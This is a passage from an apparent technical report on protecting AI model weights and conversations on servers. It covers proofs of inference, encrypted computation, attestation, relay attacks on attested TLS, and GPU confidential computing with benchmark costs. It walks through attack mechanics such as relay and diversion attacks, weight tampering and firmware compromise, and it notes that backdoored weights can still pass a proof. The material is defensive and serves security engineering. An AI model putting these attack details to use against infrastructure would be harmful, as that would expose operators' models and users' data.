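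### Proofs of inference

Cryptographic proofs let a customer check the whole calculation without receiving all those results. The company first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without listing them. With each answer, the server sends a proof that the committed model produced it from the given prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

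The usual approach is to write every step of the model's computation as an equation and have the verifier test random combinations of the equations. Many systems use a method called sumcheck to verify a long sum without adding up its terms. In each round, the verifier picks a random number, and the prover uses it to replace the claim with one about a sum half as long. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. These random choices make the verifier very unlikely to accept a false claim.

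These proofs now take much less time to produce. In 2024, zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports reducing the time per parameter and token by a factor of 40 to 64. On one NVIDIA GPU, Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds, and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens at public GPU prices. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

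Sable has to replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because a proof needs an exact result and a GPU's rounding varies between runs. The customer therefore gets a proof about a slightly different model from the one the company trained. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original 86.3 percent of the time, and its perplexity was 8.3 percent higher. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge exam and school maths problems.

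Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so for now the system suits openly published models.

Anthropic's FlashProve, also from 2026, does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token. One H100 GPU handled about 111 tokens per second in large batches, or roughly 9 seconds for each passage of 1,024 tokens. Each proof is about 18.8 megabytes and by default confirms only the next token after the passage. FlashProve does not check the random sampling used to generate text. Sable covers a whole reply of up to 16,384 tokens, including the sampling.

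Smaller experiments are harder to compare. *NanoZK* (2026) proves layers separately, with proofs of only a few kilobytes each, but its times for a model as large as GPT-2 are extrapolated from narrower models.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, accept a weaker guarantee to save time. The server commits to every intermediate value in the network. The verifier then picks a random output and traces a random path back to the input, checking one value a in each layer:

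a = φ(sum of weight × value from the previous layer),

where φ is the layer's non-linear function. Testing unconnected values at random worked badly, because the differences between two models tend to appear only in the later layers. Creating such a proof takes milliseconds, whereas earlier cryptographic proofs for models with billions of parameters took minutes.

The method is meant to reveal that a server has used a substantially different model, such as a cheaper one. It is much less suited to detecting the small changes an intruder might make. If the layers are fully connected and someone alters the weights of one value in a layer of 4,096, a random path has only about a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that value. The verifier would need around 2,800 paths for an even chance of detecting the change.

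A full proof would catch even that change, and would have exposed Eclypsium's altered weights. An intruder with complete control of the server can refuse to send a proof but cannot realistically forge one. Under standard assumptions, Solberg puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 1 in 10³¹. The customer still needs the commitment to the right weights and a trustworthy device to check the proof. If someone planted a backdoor in the weights before the company committed to them, the proof will still be valid.

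Proofs of inference do not keep anything secret from the server that creates them, because it has to read the weights, the question and the answer. The zero-knowledge property only prevents the proof from revealing them to whoever checks it.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption hides a customer's question from the server that answers it. The customer encrypts the question, the server runs the model on the encrypted data, and the customer decrypts the answer. An attacker who controls the server's kernel can copy all of its memory but cannot read the conversation, because the decryption key never leaves the customer's device.

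Some ciphers let a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. These two operations are enough for a model's matrix arithmetic, and polynomials can approximate the other steps. However, each encrypted number contains a little random noise, which grows with every multiplication. Before the noise makes the data unrecoverable, the server has to refresh the number with a procedure called bootstrapping, which takes far more computation than the multiplication.

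As a result, the computing overhead is much higher than for proofs. THOR, which Jungho Moon and colleagues presented in 2025, took 10 minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a language model from 2018 with 110 million parameters. The model in Solberg's main test was about 300 times larger. BERT-base also only reads text, whereas a chatbot has to run its model again for every token it writes.

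Encryption alone does not guarantee a correct answer. An intruder can run the encrypted question through altered weights, and the result will decrypt normally. The server also usually holds the weights unencrypted, so an intruder can still copy them. A customer who wanted both secrecy and correctness would need a proof that the server did the encrypted calculation correctly, which would add the computing overhead of one method to that of the other.

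### Running a sample again

A company can also rerun some of its questions on a second machine and compare the answers. If it checks a random share q of all answers, an intruder who changes k of them goes undetected with probability (1 − q)^k. With 1 percent checked, an intruder who changes 500 answers has less than a 1 percent chance of going undetected, while one who changes a single answer for one chosen victim has a 99 percent chance. Rerunning questions is therefore better at finding widespread tampering than a targeted attack, unless the company checks the most important answers more often.

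The second machine can work faster than the first because it already has the finished answer and can process all the tokens in one pass instead of writing them one by one. But it must allow for small rounding differences between GPUs. TOPLOC, a 2025 method, has the server save a compact record of certain intermediate values, about 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same model then tests whether its own values are close enough to the recorded ones. Solberg notes that this gives approximate, statistical evidence rather than an exact proof.

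If two servers disagree about the result of a calculation, a referee can find out which is right without repeating all of it. Anchuri and colleagues describe a method in which the referee asks both servers for their results halfway through. If these match, the error is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this narrows a billion steps down to one in about 30 rounds, and the referee calculates only that step. At least one server has to be honest, because two servers with the same compromised firmware could give the same wrong answer and never trigger a dispute.

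Rerunning questions on another machine protects correctness but weakens secrecy, because that machine also holds the conversation and the weights. The table compares the methods, whose overheads were measured on different models and hardware.

| Method | Reported cost | Protects correctness? | What it hides from the untrusted machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | 6 to 20 times faster than running an image model entirely in a TEE | Yes | The input, if masked |
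| Sable | 41 to 50 times the time needed to run the model | Yes | Nothing |
| FlashProve | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | Yes, one token by default | Nothing |
| Random paths | Milliseconds per proof | Only against a substantially different model | Nothing |
| Homomorphic encryption (THOR) | 10 minutes for 128 tokens with 110 million parameters | No | The question and answer |
| Rerunning 1 percent of answers | At most about 1 percent more computing | Only statistically | Nothing |

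None of these methods keeps the weights secret from the machine that runs the model. An operator who needs this secrecy has to rely on hardware isolation or keep intruders out of the machine.

### What ordinary defences still achieve

Most attackers start with a stolen login, a customer's container or an exposed management interface, and have to get from there to the kernel or firmware. Ordinary software defences can stop them before they get there.

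Patching closes known attack routes, such as the NVIDIAScape container escape and the MegaRAC login flaw, for operators who install the updates. *Attestation in the age of AI*, from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, describes patching as a continuous cycle of finding bugs, fixing them and verifying the fixes. Verification matters because some flaws let a device misreport its own state. A compromised BMC could report that it had installed an update when it had not, so the operator should confirm the version by other means.

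Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access they need. Running a model under its own user account prevents a malicious browser extension from reading its prompts. If only a few trusted programs may run code on a GPU, outsiders cannot use Rowhammer against it. Tan and colleagues recommend restricting newly admitted models' file access and outgoing network traffic, and keeping logs in a central place.

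If these barriers are independent, the attacker's chances of getting past each one multiply. For example, if an attack needs a stolen login, a kernel flaw and access to the management network, and the attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting each, one attempt in a thousand succeeds on average. In practice, a single administrator's account may provide all three, which is a reason to separate those powers.

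Monitoring works best before an intruder reaches the kernel. Failed logins, unexpected restarts and unfamiliar connections to a BMC leave records, which the server can reliably send to another machine until its kernel is compromised. After that, the operator has to rely more on equipment the intruder does not control, such as network switches that measure outgoing traffic.

Several groups are also trying to make the monitoring of running systems more systematic. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a draft open for comments until August 2026, is meant to standardise how a remote party repeatedly checks a machine. According to Invary, a security company that co-wrote the framework and sells a product for it, the checks cover the hardware, the installed software and the running kernel's state. For embedded devices, MITRE's *MID-003* recommends periodically measuring the firmware,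 page tables and memory. Such measurements narrow the gap between loading and use, but an intruder in the kernel can falsify them too unless something below the kernel takes or protects them.

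## Hardware roots of trust and remote attestation

An intruder who controls the kernel can falsify any check that starts in or above it, so a reliable check has to start below the kernel. Many machines therefore contain a hardware root of trust, a small piece of hardware and fixed code that runs first and is not checked by anything else. It can stop unapproved software from starting, or record which software started. With remote attestation, the hardware also signs this record, so someone elsewhere can verify it before sending the machine a model or a question.

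### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot stops the startup if any code in the sequence lacks a valid signature. The processor first runs code that the manufacturer fixed in the chip, and this code checks the signature on the firmware. The firmware then checks the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and the bootloader checks the kernel.

A signature shows who released a program, but not whether the program is safe. In 2023 the security company ESET analysed BlackLotus, malware that criminals were selling online. BlackLotus got past Secure Boot on fully updated Windows machines by installing an old boot program with a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw, but the machines still accepted the signature on the old version.

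Measured boot records what runs and does not stop it. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash, called a measurement, to a protected register. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only add a measurement, and the hardware then calculates

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The register returns to zero only when the machine restarts.

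Suppose an attacker has altered the bootloader but not the firmware or kernel. The four-digit values in the table are invented, and real ones usually have 64 hexadecimal digits.

| Stage added to the register | Clean machine | Altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| None (restart) | 0000 | 0000 |
| Firmware | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Bootloader | 52b9 | 9f44 |
| Kernel | e03d | 18a6 |

The firmware measures the bootloader before running it, so the register already contains 9f44 when the attacker's code starts. That code can load a clean kernel or add false measurements, but every later value is computed from 9f44. To hide the change, the attacker would need a measurement x for which H(9f44 ‖ x) = e03d. With a 256-bit hash, finding one would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the firmware then measures the altered bootloader again.

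Remote attestation only works if the code that takes the first measurement is genuine. An attacker who replaced that code could make it record the hashes of clean software, whatever the machine ran. Manufacturers therefore put it in read-only memory or have the hardware check it.

### TPM, DICE, Caliptra and OpenTitan

Most servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), usually a separate chip on the mainboard. It holds the registers and a private key for signing their contents. But the TPM records only the measurements it is sent by the processor. Someone with physical access can interfere with the connection between the TPM and the processor, for example by resetting the TPM while the processor keeps running and then sending it measurements of clean software.

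The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard for devices of all sizes, needs less hardware. The chip contains a random secret that only its fixed startup code can read. Each stage calculates a new secret for the next one:

next secret = F(current secret, H(next program)),

where F is a function that nobody can practically reverse. The stage makes its own secret inaccessible before it starts the next program. Each program derives its signing key from its secret, so altered firmware gets a different key and cannot sign as the original.

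AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra in 2022 as an open design for a root of trust that manufacturers build into their own processors, GPUs and other chips. Building it in removes the exposed connection that a separate TPM has. Caliptra measures the chip's firmware and uses DICE to create its keys. OpenTitan, led by Google and the non-profit company lowRISC, is an open design for a complete security chip. Nuvoton began producing it commercially in 2025, with Chromebooks as an early use.

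An AI server usually contains several roots of trust, including the TPM. Recent AMD and Intel server processors can also sign reports about the virtual machines they protect. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has its own root of trust, with a unique key that NVIDIA certifies. The H100 came out before the first finished version of Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, so customers cannot assume that the GPUs they rent contain it. Outsiders can check an open design for mistakes, but they still cannot easily confirm that a finished chip matches it.

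### Attestation step by step

*TrustMee* (2026) defines remote attestation as a process in which a machine sends evidence of its state to a remote verifier. An AI company that wants to run a secret model on a rented server can encrypt the weights, copy them to the server and release the key only after the server passes attestation.

The company's verifier begins by sending a long random number as a challenge. Cocos AI, a platform for running AI on protected servers, uses a 64-byte number, according to its developers (Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, *TLS and TEEs*). The report must contain this number, which shows that the hardware signed the report after the request. Otherwise, an intruder could resend a report saved from before the break-in. Keylime, an open-source attestation program, was open to this attack because it used the same number every time (Vulners, *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation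 challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*).

The verifier must also check that the number in the report matches the one it sent. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists a serious flaw that Cocos AI disclosed in August 2026. Its software could accept reports from AMD machines even if the field for this number was empty.

The server passes the challenge to its security hardware, usually with a public key the server has just created. The hardware adds the startup measurements and signs everything with a private key that the kernel cannot read. Without this signature, an intruder in the kernel could replace the real measurements with the expected ones.

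Next, the verifier checks that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware. Otherwise, an attacker could create a key pair on any laptop and use it to sign an invented report with a mathematically valid signature. On an AMD server, AMD's root key certifies an intermediate AMD key, which certifies the chip's key. The verifier already has the public root key. The chip's key also depends on its firmware version, so a chip with outdated firmware cannot sign as if it had the latest update.

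A genuine report may still describe altered software, so the verifier compares the measurements with a list of approved values. Cocos AI's list also sets minimum firmware versions and can require a particular chip. In August 2026 Edgeless Systems, which makes the confidential-computing software Contrast, disclosed that some substituted software images could pass a check against the lists Contrast generated. Sardar and colleagues rate the severity of this flaw between 9 and 10 out of 10.

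Keeping a list of acceptable TPM register values up to date is difficult. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* explains that a single register can cover the firmware version, processor patches and early startup settings, so updating any of them changes its value. If an operator approves three firmware versions, four patches and five groups of settings, the register has 60 acceptable values. Servers therefore also keep a log of the separate measurements. The verifier can recalculate the register's value from the log and, if the result matches the signed value, check each entry individually.

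If everything matches, the company encrypts the model key with the public key in the report and sends it to the server. Only the attested software has the matching private key, so only that software can decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes an arrangement in which the model's owner sets the conditions for releasing the key and a separate authority releases it. The company that runs the server controls its network, storage and startup, but never receives the key. If the server already had readable weights, an intruder could copy them even after a failed check.

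When a model runs on a GPU, the key that decrypts its weights should be released only after both the processor and the GPU pass attestation. Otherwise, approved software could decrypt the weights and send them to a GPU with altered firmware. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* examined whether attestation can cover both components consistently, using Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs in Google's cloud. The evaluation used separate verification services from Intel and NVIDIA, so a customer may have to trust both companies.

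### What a valid report does not show

An attestation report identifies software by its hash, so approved software with a security flaw still produces a valid report. The same is true of a model with a backdoor, even if it comes with the signed training records that Tan and colleagues propose.

Approved software can also misuse data. The protection described in NVIDIA's document does not guard against applications that record users' prompts, or against dishonest administrators of the service that releases the keys. A customer who wants conversations kept private therefore needs to know what the approved software does with them.

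Attestation verifies a workload's initial state (Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy et al., 2025), so even a newly signed report will not show changes made in memory after loading.

An ordinary attestation report also does not show where the machine is. A processor in a guarded data centre and the same model in an attacker's basement can produce equally valid reports. The report may include the chip's serial number, but the customer then needs a reliable list of the chips in the data centre. Sardar and colleagues mention that participants in the standards discussions have asked where customers would get such a list. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving which organisation a machine belongs to. This would help a customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings, but not one who suspects the company itself.

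Anyone who obtains a chip's signing key can sign false attestation reports on another computer, and researchers have obtained such keys by tapping memory traffic. An attacker who stole the manufacturer's root key could also certify chips that do not exist.

### Relay attacks on attested TLS

An accurate attestation report may describe a different machine from the one the customer is connected to. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on keys. In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation report, so the customer can check the machine before sending it a question or a model key.

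In a relay attack, the attacker's machine answers the customer and passes on a report from a genuine server. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned of this danger. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined seven ways of binding a report to a connection during the handshake and found that none prevented relay attacks. They used ProVerif, a program that treats the cryptography as unbreakable and searches for ways to defeat a protocol by intercepting, changing and sending messages.

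They tested four values that a server could include in its report, and three combinations of them:

- the random number that the customer's software sends in every TLS handshake
- a separate random number for attestation
- a value calculated from the customer's first message, called an early exporter
- the server's public key

A random number from the customer does not by itself prevent a relay attack. The attacker can forward the number to the genuine server, which returns a fresh, valid report containing it, and then pass that report to the customer. The TLS early exporter has the same weakness, because the attacker can forward the customer's first message unchanged.

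Including the server's public key makes the attack harder, because the attacker then has to sign the handshake with the matching private key, which should never leave the genuine server's protected memory. The attack works again if the private key leaks through a software flaw or a side channel, or if the attacker can predict it. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors supply insufficiently random numbers while indicating success. A program that used these numbers might create a predictable key, and the attestation report would still be valid.

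None of the seven methods includes the secret that the two ends of the connection share. In TLS, the customer's software chooses a secret number x and sends gˣ, and the server chooses y and sends gʸ. Both can then calculate gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper cannot. In a small example, g is 5 and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. If x is 6 and y is 15, the customer sends 8, the server sends 19, and both calculate the shared secret 2.

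An attacker in the middle can choose 13 as a secret number and send the customer 21 instead of 19. The customer and the attacker then both calculate 18, while the genuine server still calculates 2. If the server's report contained a hash of its shared secret, the customer would see that it did not match the hash of 18 and could disconnect. Without such a hash, the customer accepts the report and encrypts everything with a key the attacker shares.

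Sardar also worked with Mariam Moustafa and Tuomas Aura on diversion attacks, in which the attacker redirects the customer to another machine that passes the checks, such as one in the attacker's possession. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) treats relay and diversion as two ways for the attacker to read the customer's request while the genuine service still does the expected work. A chatbot user would receive normal answers and have no reason to suspect an attack.

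### How serious the flaw is

The official vulnerability record CVE-2026-33697 covers only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, according to CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*. Some coverage makes it look broader. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) mentions it together with Contrast and Meta's Private Processing, a system for WhatsApp. Edgeless Systems published its own notice about relay attacks on Contrast in July 2026.

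In September, Sardar and colleagues still described both Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. In their July slides, they said that Meta's reports contained only the random number from the TLS handshake, but by September they listed an updated specification that combines a separate random number with the server's public key. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attack. Miladinovic and colleagues note that this review did not use formal methods such as ProVerif.

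To attack a system that puts the public key in the attestation report, an attacker must first steal the private key from protected memory. Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection, so the attacker would have to extract it before the handshake ends. This is much harder than using a stolen key that stays valid for months. Miladinovic and colleagues nevertheless accept the criticism, because attestation provides no further protection if the key leaks.

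The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with the lower scores of several attacks on protected hardware, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of the system. The comparison is not very informative because two of the hardware attacks on their list have no score. The researchers say they took no data from real systems, and they have not released their attack code.

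OpenCVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) lists no complete workaround. Operators can reduce the risk by updating firmware, checking every available field in the attestation report and requiring both sides to present certificates from a trusted authority.

### Repairs and the unfinished standard

Sardar and colleagues recommend attestation after the handshake, when both sides have the keys for the rest of the connection. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for this. The customer's software opens an ordinary TLS connection and then requests a report. The server includes in the report a value tied to that connection, which the customer's software checks against its own calculation. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the customer and the server, so the value in a forwarded report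 will not match the one the customer's software calculates.

The customer can request another report at any time while the connection is open. But the connection opens before the first check, so the customer's software must not send prompts or keys until that check is complete. Privasys, another company whose software was affected, moved two of its programs to this method in September 2026.

Attestation can also take place before the connection is made. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, recommends checking each machine first, giving it a shared secret if it passes, and using that secret to authenticate the connection, so that an attacker without the secret could not take part. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a product based on this approach. The method still needs a safe way to deliver the secret to the right machine, and anyone who later steals the secret can impersonate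 that machine.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, has a working group called SEAT on attested connections. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for researchers to analyse the protocol formally while the group is writing it, and forbids changes to existing TLS messages. That ban probably rules out a repair that Sardar and colleagues proposed for attestation during the handshake, because the repair changes the message in which the server signs the handshake. Even that repair would tie the attestation report only to the handshake keys, since the keys for the customer's data depend on messages that the server sends after the report.

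By October 2026 the group had adopted only a document on use cases, according to the IETF's list of drafts. One vulnerable proposal was withdrawn by its authors in July, but a successor that also sends the report during the handshake remains under discussion. Four of the successor's five authors also co-wrote the proposal for attestation after the handshake. That proposal was on the agenda for the IETF's 127th meeting, but as of 2 November the group had still not adopted it.

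## Isolating AI workloads with encrypted memory

Attestation can show that a rented server started the right software, but the hypervisor can normally still read that software's memory. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a TEE, and the processor encrypts its memory so that the hypervisor, the host's kernel and the data centre's staff cannot read it. The two main versions are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP. Since 2023 NVIDIA has extended the protection to GPUs.

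### How TDX and SEV-SNP protect memory

The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a different temporary key. An encryption unit in the memory controller, the part of the processor that exchanges data with the memory chips, encrypts all data written to those chips and decrypts it when it is read back. The hypervisor never receives the keys. On AMD processors, a small security processor on the same chip manages them.

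Encryption alone does not fully protect a virtual machine's memory from a malicious hypervisor, because the hypervisor normally controls the table that maps the virtual machine's addresses to physical pages of memory. For example, a virtual machine might keep its current list of authorised users in one page and an outdated list in another. The hypervisor could not read either list, but it could swap the two pages in the table. The processor would then decrypt the outdated list correctly, and the virtual machine would use it in place of the current one.

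SEV-SNP prevents this with a reverse map table, which records the owner of every 4-kilobyte page and the address at which the owner uses it. The processor checks this table when software accesses memory, so the swap causes an error. The virtual machine also has to accept each new page before using it. On a server with a terabyte of memory, the table has about 268 million 16-byte entries and takes up roughly 4 gigabytes.

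In TDX, the TDX module manages the virtual machines' private memory. The module is a program signed by Intel that runs in a protected processor mode between the hypervisor and the virtual machines. It keeps the page tables for private memory and records the owner of each page. The hypervisor must call the module to add or remove a page, and the virtual machine must accept each added page.

Both systems protect everything inside the virtual machine equally, including its operating system. This makes them easier to use than SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs, because existing software runs without changes. But as Forough and colleagues point out, this design also requires trusting much more code. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine's kernel can read the weights and conversations despite the encryption.

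### What the hypervisor still controls

The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets. It can pause the machine, disconnect it from the network or switch it off, and neither TDX nor SEV-SNP is meant to prevent that. The hypervisor can also detect when the virtual machine is busy and how much data it sends.

Input and output also pass through the hypervisor. Network cards and drives cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine sets aside unencrypted pages to share with them. Software in the virtual machine has to encrypt data before placing it there, normally with TLS for network traffic and disk encryption for files. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) note in *Confidential LLM Inference* that TDX does not encrypt files automatically, so the operator can read them if a developer forgets to encrypt them.

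The same restriction should block the attack that Eclypsium described, in which a hijacked data processing unit reaches a model in main memory. The unit's direct memory access would be limited to the shared pages.

### Adding a GPU

Unlike a network card, which can pass on encrypted data, a GPU has to compute with the data, so the weights and prompts must be unencrypted in its own memory. NVIDIA's H100 therefore has a confidential mode that reserves most of this memory as a protected region. A hardware firewall blocks the host from the region and from most of the GPU's control registers. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the mode also disables a debugging port and the performance counters, and limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health.

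Weights reach the GPU in five steps:

1. The NVIDIA driver in the confidential virtual machine agrees on a secret with the GPU and derives session keys from it. An H100 uses 44 of them for different kinds of traffic.
2. After attestation, the software in the virtual machine receives the model key and decrypts the weights in private memory.
3. The driver software encrypts the weights again with a session key and places them in a staging buffer, which is in shared memory.
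4. The GPU copies the data from the buffer and checks that nobody has changed it.
5. The GPU decrypts the weights into its protected region.

Prompts take the same route, and answers return along it. The driver and the GPU each count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so the GPU rejects old messages that an attacker resends. Someone who recorded traffic on the PCIe bus, as in the Hermes attack, would get only encrypted weights.

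The GPU's guarantee depends on the processor's. The virtual machine holds the unencrypted weights in step 2, stores the session keys and can fully configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks TDX or SEV-SNP can therefore copy the weights before they reach the GPU, or replace them with altered ones. The GPU would accept the altered weights because the driver had encrypted them with the right key, and its attestation report would still be valid.

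Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes an alternative in which only the GPU or other AI chip can decrypt the data. The main processor would only forward encrypted data, so it would not need a TEE. NVIDIA's confidential mode does not work this way.

### Hopper and Blackwell compared

Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says data stays encrypted in GPU memory, while Tinfoil (2026) says it does not.

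Tinfoil appears to be right that data-centre GPUs do not encrypt their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The H100, from the Hopper generation, does not. The evidence for the newer Blackwell generation is less direct. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, which covers both generations, describes encryption on every path into and out of the GPU, but no encryption of the HBM itself. It does mention keys for "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which may have caused some of the confusion.

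A GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is in the same package as its processor, so an attacker cannot easily insert a small circuit, called an interposer, between them to record the traffic. Opening the package would probably destroy the chip, and NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its threat model.

Hopper and Blackwell differ more clearly in how they handle NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Large models need this connection because they do not fit on one GPU. Hopper's confidential mode at first supported only one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe for servers with eight GPUs, but left NVLink unencrypted in this mode to improve performance. Someone who managed to tap the links inside such a server could read the intermediate results that the GPUs exchange.

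Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware for NVLink, but the software came later than the chips. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one user could not get NVLink to appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. A user later confirmed that it worked on B200 systems with driver version 590.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
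|---|---|---|
| Data in HBM | Unencrypted | Unencrypted, according to Tinfoil |
| Traffic between processor and GPU | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, through staging buffers |
| GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | One, or eight with Protected PCIe | Up to eight |
| Traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |

Blackwell is also designed to let the GPU read a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link, without the staging buffer. The processor, GPU and operating system must all support this, and it was not yet available on the system Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises that its next generation will protect a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors.

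### What the GPU's encryption leaves visible

NVIDIA publishes few details of its confidential mode, and much of the software is closed-source. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how the mode works on one H100 in a server with SEV-SNP. They modified the open parts of the driver to record its exchanges with the GPU and inspected the staging buffers from the host.

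They first tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's main register space. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 positions returned other values. No public documentation explains what each register does, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these values are sensitive.

Gu and colleagues then examined six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU. On one, the driver sends commands to the processor that manages the GPU. The commands are encrypted, but their headers and the positions of the next commands to read and write are not. Someone who controls the host can follow this activity and could change the positions so that the GPU skips, repeats or reorders commands. They did not show that this lets an attacker steal weights or conversations.

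Some of the other paths had smaller leaks. Large transfers took measurably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal a transfer's size. The commands that erase GPU memory are signed, so an attacker can read but not alter them, but the signal that the erasure has finished is unprotected. An attacker might be able to forge that signal and make the driver treat the memory as empty before it is, although the experiments did not test this.

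The path that carries the weights and prompts was the hardest to check because it belongs to CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs, whose central parts are closed source. The researchers saw CUDA request the expected keys and call encryption functions, but they could not confirm that it encrypts everything it should, so customers have to trust NVIDIA on this point.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. They recommend encrypting the headers as well as the commands, and making the timing of transfers independent of their size.

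### The cost in speed

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations, because the GPU works on unencrypted data in its own memory. The delays arise when the GPU exchanges commands or data with the processor or other GPUs. The measured performance loss ranges from almost nothing to more than a third, depending on the software.

| Test | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
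| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100 | Mistral 7B | 15.0% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, improved software | Qwen2.5-72B | Usually about 1% or less |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
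| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

The second and third rows come from Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They report larger drops than the table does, 17.7 and 21.1 percent, because they divided the difference by the confidential speed instead of the normal one. In confidential mode, the first token of an answer also took 21.8 percent longer to arrive with Mistral and 27.8 percent longer with Qwen. Qwen reached its limit at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests running at once, compared with 1.01 requests per second with 40 running at once in normal mode. The study did not measure which part of the system caused the delays.

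Asad and Grunseid traced the cost on Blackwell in more detail. Each time the processor sends the GPU a piece of work, the encrypted command path adds about 12 microseconds. A language model may need many such submissions for every token, so

extra time per step ≈ number of submissions × 12 microseconds.

When handling eight requests at once, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters took 4.51 milliseconds per step in normal mode and 6.79 in confidential mode. The 2.28-millisecond difference corresponds to about 185 submissions. Bundling many submissions into one reduces the slowdown. In an artificial test with 181 submissions per step, confidential mode made the GPU 2.41 times slower when the processor sent them separately and 1.04 times slower when it sent them as a bundle.

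The other large slowdown on a single GPU came from copying each new token back to the processor. Serving software normally does this while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy, which caused the 34 to 39 percent loss with standard software. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread removed almost all of that loss.

With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software cannot remove. It reduced the bandwidth between B200s by about 10 to 18 percent. A whole service lost much less throughput when answers were long, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt. On eight GPUs, confidential mode reduced throughput by 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens and by about 1 percent for answers of 2,048. Training requires more communication and ran 10 to 13 percent slower in most tests.

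Loading a model also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to the GPU at between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes per second, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 without encryption. A 100-gigabyte model would take 10 to 29 seconds to load instead of about 2, a delay that hardly matters for a service that runs for weeks.

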